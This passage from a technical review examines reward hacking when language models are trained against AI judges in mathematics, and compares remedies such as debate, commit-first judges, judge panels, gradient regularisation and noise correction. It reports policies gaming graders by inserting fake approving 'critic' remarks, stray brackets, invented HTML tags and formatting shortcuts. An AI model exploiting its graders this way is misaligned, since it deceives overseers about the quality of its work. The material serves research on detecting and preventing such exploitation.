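The training algorithm can also make verifiers more lenient. Yang and colleagues observed that their verifiers tended to accept too many proofs early in training. A response that accepts a proof can be short, but one that rejects a proof has to explain the flaw. Standard GRPO gives each response the same total weight, so each word in a 100-word response has nine times as much influence as each word in a 900-word response. When short acceptances happened to be right, training therefore strengthened them disproportionately.

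Weighting every word equally, as DAPO does, caused the opposite problem by making the verifier increasingly long-winded. Yang and colleagues settled on a mixture of 60% GRPO's rule and 40% DAPO's. In the example, this would give the short response 34% of the total weight, compared with 50% under GRPO and 10% under DAPO. They also had another model reject repetitive or incoherent critiques, because these could still earn a reward by ending in the right verdict and then quickly became more common.

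The trained 8-billion-parameter verifier judged 76.8% of the 238 test proofs correctly, up from 71.6%. Its accuracy on different kinds of flawed proof implies that the share of bad proofs it accepted (FPR) fell from about 56% to 43%, while the share of good proofs it accepted (TPR) stayed near 90%. The 32-billion-parameter version judged 82.4% of the test proofs correctly.

### Stricter verdicts without better mathematics

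A team from NVIDIA and two other institutions had less success when it trained a judge on human labels from the Open Proof Corpus. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes tests of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several sets of instructions. The model's leniency depended heavily on the instructions. On 204 proofs from recent competitions, only 23% of the proofs it accepted under the corpus's own instructions were correct. Stricter instructions raised that share to 58%, but the model then also rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

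Reinforcement learning removed most of this dependence on the prompt. With the corpus's instructions, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, and the judge still accepted 95% of correct proofs. But the team also tested the judge on difficult problems with known answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Because the numbers are equal, the published figures can be converted into TPR and FPR:

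| Judge with the corpus's instructions | Correct among accepted solutions | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 67% | 44% |
| After training | 63% | 17% | 10% |

The FPR fell sharply, but so did the TPR. The judge had become much stricter without becoming noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect it had mainly learned to recognise poor proof-writing, such as missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics more deeply. A policy trained against such a judge might supply the missing justifications, whether or not they are valid.

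The labelled proofs themselves may encourage superficial judgement. The researchers tested a rule that marked a proof wrong if it contained the word "triangle", right if it contained a row of three hyphens, and wrong otherwise. The rule agreed with 65% of the labels in the corpus's test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. If a judge learned this shortcut, a policy trained against it could easily raise its reward by adding hyphens.

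In this study, the team used judges to choose among finished proofs and did not train a policy to write them. On a USAMO problem that GPT-OSS-120B could barely solve, the team generated 256 proofs, selected 16 through pairwise comparisons and then judged each of the 16 proofs 32 times. This method found a correct proof in half of the attempts, while a simpler selection method found one in none.

On harder problems, selecting proofs with a judge became risky. The researchers had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of the two most difficult problems from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, a false positive rate of about 15%. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts fixed this. GPT-5 made these mistakes even though it was considerably stronger than the model that wrote the proofs. If mistakes occurred at random at this rate, about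 72% of GRPO groups of eight false proofs would contain at least one that the judge accepted.

### Why good results do not rule out inherited leniency

A policy can become better at mathematics and more prone to its grader's errors at the same time. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, accuracy more than doubled in three rounds while plausible errors nearly tripled. Testing only accuracy at that point would have shown a large improvement and missed the increase in plausible errors.

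Competition results are especially uninformative about this because developers usually submit the best proof from a long search. Suppose a policy writes a correct proof 10% of the time and a persuasive false one 30% of the time. A careful search may still find a correct proof for nearly every problem, but someone who asks for a single proof will get a persuasive false one three times as often as a correct one.

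In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used imitation and reinforcement learning to train two specialised versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs. These two models and the general version together scored 30 of 42 points on the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal. The system generated, checked and revised many candidate proofs before selecting each submission in a separate stage, so the score measures the whole system's performance, not the quality of a typical proof from one model.

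*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test, though outside mathematics. The researchers trained policies on medical and scientific questions with one of two graders, then checked the rewards against a panel of other judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. With the stronger grader, the reward and the panel's score rose closely together and exploitation was less severe, but the panel still rejected 15–28% of the points that this grader newly awarded during training. The panel's judges might share some of the graders' weaknesses, so human experts would be a better reference for proofs.

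Developers of commercial systems have published less about their graders. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues called the training methods behind the proprietary systems that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO "largely undisclosed". They also criticised DeepSeekMath-V2's release for omitting the training data and reward functions, and noted that Nomos-1, a 30-billion-parameter proof writer with public weights, came without a detailed training recipe. Outsiders can use public weights to measure how lenient or error-prone the finished model is, but to find out whether training made it worse, they also need the model from before reinforcement learning and the grader that supplied the reward.

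QED-Nano's developers have released nearly everything required for such a test, including the model from the imitation stage, the training problems and the code. Other researchers could have the imitation-stage and final models write proofs of the same new problems, without any search or selection, and ask experts to grade the proofs without telling them which model wrote each one. If GPT-OSS-20B overrated the final model's proofs by more than the imitation-stage model's, the final model would have learned to exploit its grader. Repeating the later training from the imitation-stage model with a more accurate grader would then show how many of the remaining errors a stricter reward could have removed.

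## Experiments on reducing the exploitation of judges

Developers can counter a lenient judge by helping it find errors, making it solve the problem before it gives a verdict, adding more judges, restricting how the policy changes, or correcting the rewards afterwards. The experiments on these remedies are hard to compare because the policies exploited their judges in different ways. For example, stopping a policy from submitting a stray bracket is much easier than stopping it from submitting a plausible wrong solution.

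### A critic that argues against the solution

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those on the AIME. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in this case a judge's verdicts. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw no reference answers and was not updated during training. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

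In the baseline, the judge reads the policy's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. It gives eight independent verdicts, and the reward is the share that favour the solution. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, which the judge reads alongside the solution. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both solver and critic under different instructions and learns both roles at once. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018, in the hope that a judge can recognise an error it could not have found alone.

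The table gives the highest accuracy that each version reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

To put the gain from debate in perspective, Kenton and colleagues compare it with the gain from true answers. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

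$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the answer key. This estimate is uncertain, partly because the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the debate peak is really higher than the baseline peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

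### Why the later decline matters more than the peak

The baseline's mathematical accuracy peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The judge introduced earlier, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%, would score 0.73 on a policy that is right 40% of the time. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

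This difference matters more in practice than the two points of peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found each run's peak by comparing its checkpoints with the true answers. A developer who relies on a judge usually has no answer key and sees only that the reward is still rising, so they will probably train past the peak without noticing. The table therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice, because it uses a checkpoint that such a developer could not have identified. The stopping point matters much less under debate.

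The baseline policy learned to write approving comments into its own solutions, as though they came from the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The policy counted only the orders in which letter 9 is typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the policy's solution, which included a remark that the critic "can't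 find flaws", although this run had no critic.

Exploiting the judge also seems to generalise more easily than mathematics does. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy exploited the judge sooner. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Some of the stability under debate could come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. However, when they matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither role seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run, and accuracy still held up from then on. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would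 help separate the effect of slower training from that of debate.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. A critic that always wins also ruins the solver's training, since correct and wrong solutions then earn nearly the same low reward.

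Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded them. All three limits worked, although at 150 words the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues believe that without some such restriction, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge. The drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

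A short critique can be enough for a judge to reject a flawed solution. In one problem, the policy's solution required a cubic equation to have three positive roots but checked only a weaker condition. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the cubic has just one real root at the claimed minimum, and the judge rejected the solution.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and another to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Late in training, both versions behaved the same way. They pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The critic loses reward when it agrees with the solver, so it learned to stop agreeing.

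Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with true labels to find out what limited its performance. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, possibly because the judge was inconsistent or tended to keep its initial verdict. Better critics alone may therefore not close the remaining gap to true answers.

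### Weaker judges and a less favourable experiment

A weaker judge benefited more from debate. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge very quickly without a critic. A critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, the policy became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic. Letting the solver reply did not help the normal judge.

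In debates before the weak judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the solver responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations. Accuracy still improved, so debate can apparently help training even when much of what the debaters write is misleading.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment in Wells and colleagues' *Research update* on debate games (2026). The solver also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues think the task was too easy. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had nearly mastered the MATH dataset before training. They believe this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and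 stronger models, and updated all of the policy's parameters.

That explanation is plausible, but neither experiment isolates these differences. The two results may also be more similar than they seem, because the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment exploited the judge until the word limit stopped them.

Simpler changes to the baseline did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline steeper. A frozen critic was no better than no critic, which suggests that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

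Debate takes more training steps to reach its peak, requires a critique of each solution, and requires developers to keep two competing roles in balance. Using separate models for the solver and the critic would avoid interference between the roles but double the memory required.

### Judges that commit to their own answer first

A judge that reads a solution before working out the answer tends to follow the solution's reasoning, including its errors. Zhou calls this anchoring and used 128 grade-school problems to test a simple way to prevent it. The wrong answers came from the policy trained on its own verdicts.

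When told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's solution still in view, reduced this false positive rate (FPR) to 1.2%. The judge's own answers were correct 97% of the time. The method also worked for a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters, whose $J$ (TPR minus FPR) rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

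The improvement has a straightforward explanation. Suppose that the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making a mistake that leads to the same wrong answer. If $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, this means that

$$\text{FPR} \leq 1 - s$$

Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its FPR could be at most about 7% if it compared each response with an answer it had worked out independently. The rate would usually be well below that limit, because two solvers who are both wrong often reach different answers. The judge instructed to recompute had an FPR of 71.9%, about ten times the limit, which indicates that its "own" answers were not independent.

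Zhou also used this approach as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution, and the policy earned a reward if their answers matched. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge had accepted most of the wrong answers on the same problems. The policy did not learn to exploit the reward in these runs, but its accuracy hardly changed, so there is no evidence that it learned better mathematics.

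The method works only if the judge can solve the problems. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by having judges choose the best of 16 programs and measuring how far the share of chosen programs they accepted exceeded the share that worked. Committing first cut this excess from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for one with 1.7 billion.

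A judge that commits to its own answer first will reject correct solutions to any problem it fails to solve. If it solves only 30% of a set of hard problems, it will accept roughly 30% of the correct solutions, and the limit on its false positive rate is 70%, which is too high to be useful. Committing first therefore helps least when the policy is better at solving the problems than the judge, which is the situation debate is meant for.

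The solving judge produces its own reference answer. If it does this without seeing the policy's solutions, it can use the same answer to grade every attempt at a problem, which saves compute. But it needs enough tokens to reason through the problem. In Zhou's runs with a Gemma policy, the solving judge could use 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so some of the difference between them may come from the extra reasoning.

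Proofs are a harder case because there is no short answer to match. A judge could write its own proof first, but a correct proof by the policy might look completely different. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a rubric. Existing marking schemes are similar, since developers usually write them before grading begins. Yet most judges with such schemes still gave too many points to Ospanov and colleagues' proofs with planted errors.

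### Why additional judges helped little

If three judges each accept 20% of wrong solutions and their errors are independent, all three will accept a given wrong solution only 0.8% of the time. If they all accept the same 20%, requiring them to agree doesn't lower the error rate.

Zhou's model of this assumes that judges respond to a common quality, namely how convincing a wrong solution looks. Let $x$ be that quality and $q_i(x)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts the solution. If every $q_i$ rises with $x$, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent, then

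$$\text{FPR}_{\text{all agree}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(x)\Big] \;\geq\; \prod_i \text{FPR}_i$$

The right-hand side is the rate we would expect if the judges' errors were independent. Training makes the problem worse by moving the policy towards more convincing errors, which raises every judge's FPR at once.

Zhou tested a panel of three judges from different model families (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) that accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows the results of only one of the three runs, the one most favourable to the panel.

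| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FPR of the strictest judge, Llama | 48% | 57% |
| Panel's FPR if errors were unrelated | 24% | 47% |
| Panel's actual FPR | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel accepted only slightly fewer wrong answers than Llama did alone, so the other two judges contributed almost nothing. Over all three runs, the panel's FPR after training averaged 65%.

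The policy in this experiment had trained only against the Qwen judge. When Zhou then used the three-judge panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. True accuracy did not change. Apparently, having to satisfy three judges at once had taught the policy to make errors that convince judges in general.

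Changing the voting rule cannot solve this, because unanimity, majority voting and averaging all pass a solution that every judge accepts. An extra judge is more useful if it works differently from the others, for example by solving the problem first.

### Limiting how the policy changes

The usual way to restrain a policy is the KL penalty, which discourages it from moving away from its initial version. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative that lets the policy move any distance but steers it away from places where the reward changes abruptly.

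They argue that many exploits are sharp peaks in the reward. A stray bracket, for example, may turn a rejected answer into an accepted one although the mathematics is no better. Near such a peak, small changes to the policy have large effects on the reward, so the gradient of the reward is large. Gradient regularisation therefore subtracts a penalty for the size of the gradient:

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

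Here $\phi$ is the policy's parameters, $J$ is its average reward (not Youden's index, as above), and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, and calculates the gradient again using the same solutions. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update.

Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on the test problems, with rule-based rewards for comparison.

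| Restraint on the policy | 0.5B, judge | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, judge | 1.5B, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy almost completely stopped giving correct answers. The policies had learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the larger policy's collapse but did little for the smaller one. When the reward came from rules, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 points. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that the penalty acts like early stopping.

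Gradient regularisation did better in every column, but the policies trained with the judge still ended up 15 and 8 points behind those trained with rules. Ackermann and colleagues report repeated runs only for the smaller policy, so the results for the larger one are less certain.

In experiments on another mathematics dataset, the method made each training step only about 1% longer. It increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the solutions took 7.4 seconds. Resetting the reference copy used in the KL penalty to the current policy at regular intervals has a similar effect, though it needs many more training steps. On a summarisation task, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%.

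A large gradient can also be a warning that the policy is exploiting the judge. In the run without restraint, the gradient grew just as the exploitation began, and a developer could have seen that growth without gold labels.

Both the penalty and the warning depend on exploits being sharp. The errors that Zhou's and Wang's policies learned may not be sharp, because a judge that favors tidy, plausible solutions will accept a wide variety of them. The reward is then high and changes little from one solution to another, so the penalty has almost no effect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even draw a policy toward a flat region of wrong answers, though they did not observe this. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model produces separate words. The most informative next test would use a judge without reference answers.

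### Judges retrained to reject empty answers

Developers can also retrain a judge to fix its known weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues showed that judges accept some answers with no content, and they released Master-RM, a judge they had trained to resist such answers. Experts don't need to label the new training examples, because a lone bracket or opening phrase is a wrong answer to any problem.

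The protection is probably narrow. Zhou points out that the errors learned in self-judging are mathematical, so a judge trained to spot empty phrases may still accept them. Even with content-free answers, Lyu and colleagues' policies soon switched to another trick when a rule blocked the first. Retraining on the wrong examples can also do harm. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on ordinary verdicts, it became more likely to accept a bracket as an answer.

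Another option is a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. A March 2026 study on tasks outside mathematics suggests that such judges are harder to exploit but can still be exploited.

### Appeals to a judge and corrections for noise

In an appeals setup, a judge such as TinyV rechecks only the answers that the rules have rejected. This limits the judge's influence less than it might seem, because the rules reject nearly all wrong answers, and the judge can still accept them. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy that learned to submit a bracket was trained this way.

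*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* combines appeals with a mathematical correction for the verifier's errors. The simplest correction rescales each reward $\tilde{R}$, which is 1 or 0, so that errors cancel out on average:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%, an accepted solution receives a reward of 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07, and a rejected one receives −0.20 / 0.75, or about −0.27. The average reward is exactly 1 for correct solutions (0.95 × 1.07 − 0.05 × 0.27) and 0 for wrong ones (0.20 × 1.07 − 0.80 × 0.27).

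This correction would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives 1.07 and −0.27 the same advantages as 1 and 0. The researchers therefore skip that step and use the corrected values directly.

Their second method needs only the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects. If that share is 5%, each accepted solution gets a weight of 0.05 and each rejected one −0.95. Correct solutions then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones a negative average, so the policy learns mainly by avoiding what the verifier rejects. To estimate the share during training, a small judge rechecks a random sample of the answers that the rules rejected.

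The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for four policies, with five repetitions.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Judge alone | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Rules with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
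| Rules with appeals and the second correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Training with the judge alone was worse than training with rules for all four policies, and it left the Llama policy worse than it was before training. Appeals without a correction beat the rules in only one case. These results are less encouraging than the earlier ones from Xu and colleagues, who selected training problems on which the rules often fail.

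Adding the correction improved on the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Some of this benefit may come from the method's unusual weighting, which emphasises rejected solutions, rather than from knowing the error rate. In a separate test with artificial noise, where the true share of wrongly rejected solutions was 20%, supplying the method with values between 10% and 30% made little difference.

The corrections assume stable error rates, so they do not protect against weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit. The researchers also tested errors that depend on the answer's format, and the corrections still worked well, with average accuracy of about 31–32% compared with 17.6% for uncorrected training. But only the share of correct solutions that were rejected varied with the format. The false positive rate (FPR) stayed at 20%, so the policy could not get more wrong answers accepted by changing their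 format.

### Testing verifiers before training

A developer can also look for a verifier's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs. Each input goes to the verifier and to a stricter version of it. If only the original accepts an input, the developer inspects it as a possible exploit.

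The tests covered only rule-based programs. One of them, a deliberately faulty checker for arithmetic, treated the first number it found in a response as the answer. It accepted 83% of the wrong responses generated by the test. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. A widely used open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 mentioned the correct value without presenting it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the developer requires.

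Ray also measured how quickly a search could find the faults. A search over a fixed set of response templates found one that fooled the arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in every trial. A simple search that kept and modified high-scoring templates earned an average reward of 0.97, though only 15% of its responses were correct.

These searches are much easier than the one a language model faces, because the templates already contain the exploits, and the experiments involved no judge and no language-model training. Still, the procedure would be easy to apply to judges. Huang and colleagues' 13 kinds of trick answer are one such test, and Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure shows which of the weaknesses found are likely to matter for a particular policy. The procedure can detect only the kinds of error that the developer thinks to include,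 so it is better suited to catching brackets and empty phrases than plausible mathematical mistakes.

### Labels, costs and evidence compared

The table compares what the remedies require and how researchers have tested them in mathematics.

| Remedy | Gold labels needed to apply it | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | None | A critic, more training steps and careful balancing | Training, with no reference answers |
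| Judge commits to its own answer | None | A capable judge that solves each problem | Short training runs and fixed answers |
| Panel of judges | None | Several judges for every solution | Training, in which the policy fooled the panel |
| KL penalty | None | Slower learning | Training, with a judge that saw the answers |
| Gradient regularisation | None | About 1% more time per step | Training, with a judge that saw the answers |
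| Judge retrained on empty answers | None for the empty answers | Retraining the judge | Fixed trick answers |
| Rules with appeals | Reference answers | A small additional judge | Training, with mixed results |
| Noise correction | Known or estimated error rates | Very little computing | Training, mostly with random errors |
| Testing the verifier | Labelled test cases | Inventing the test cases | Fixed answers and simple searches |

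The remedies that need no gold labels still require developers to choose settings, such as the critic's word limit or the strength of a penalty. Developers can spot some bad settings without labels. For example, a critic that wins nearly every debate is too strong. A penalty that is slightly too weak is harder to notice, because the reward rises whether or not the policy is exploiting the judge. Developers could choose the settings on problems with known answers and reuse them on problems without known answers, but a policy may find different weaknesses in the judge when the task changes.

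Fewer of these methods suit proofs, because appeals and the estimates for noise correction rely on reference answers, and a judge cannot simply match its own proof against the policy's. Debate might work better on proofs than on the problems that Kenton and colleagues used. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even after the critic found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to work out the answer itself. A fatal gap in a proof is enough for the judge to reject it. Kenton and colleagues did not test debate on proofs, however, and the critic would still have an incentive to present a harmless omission as fatal.
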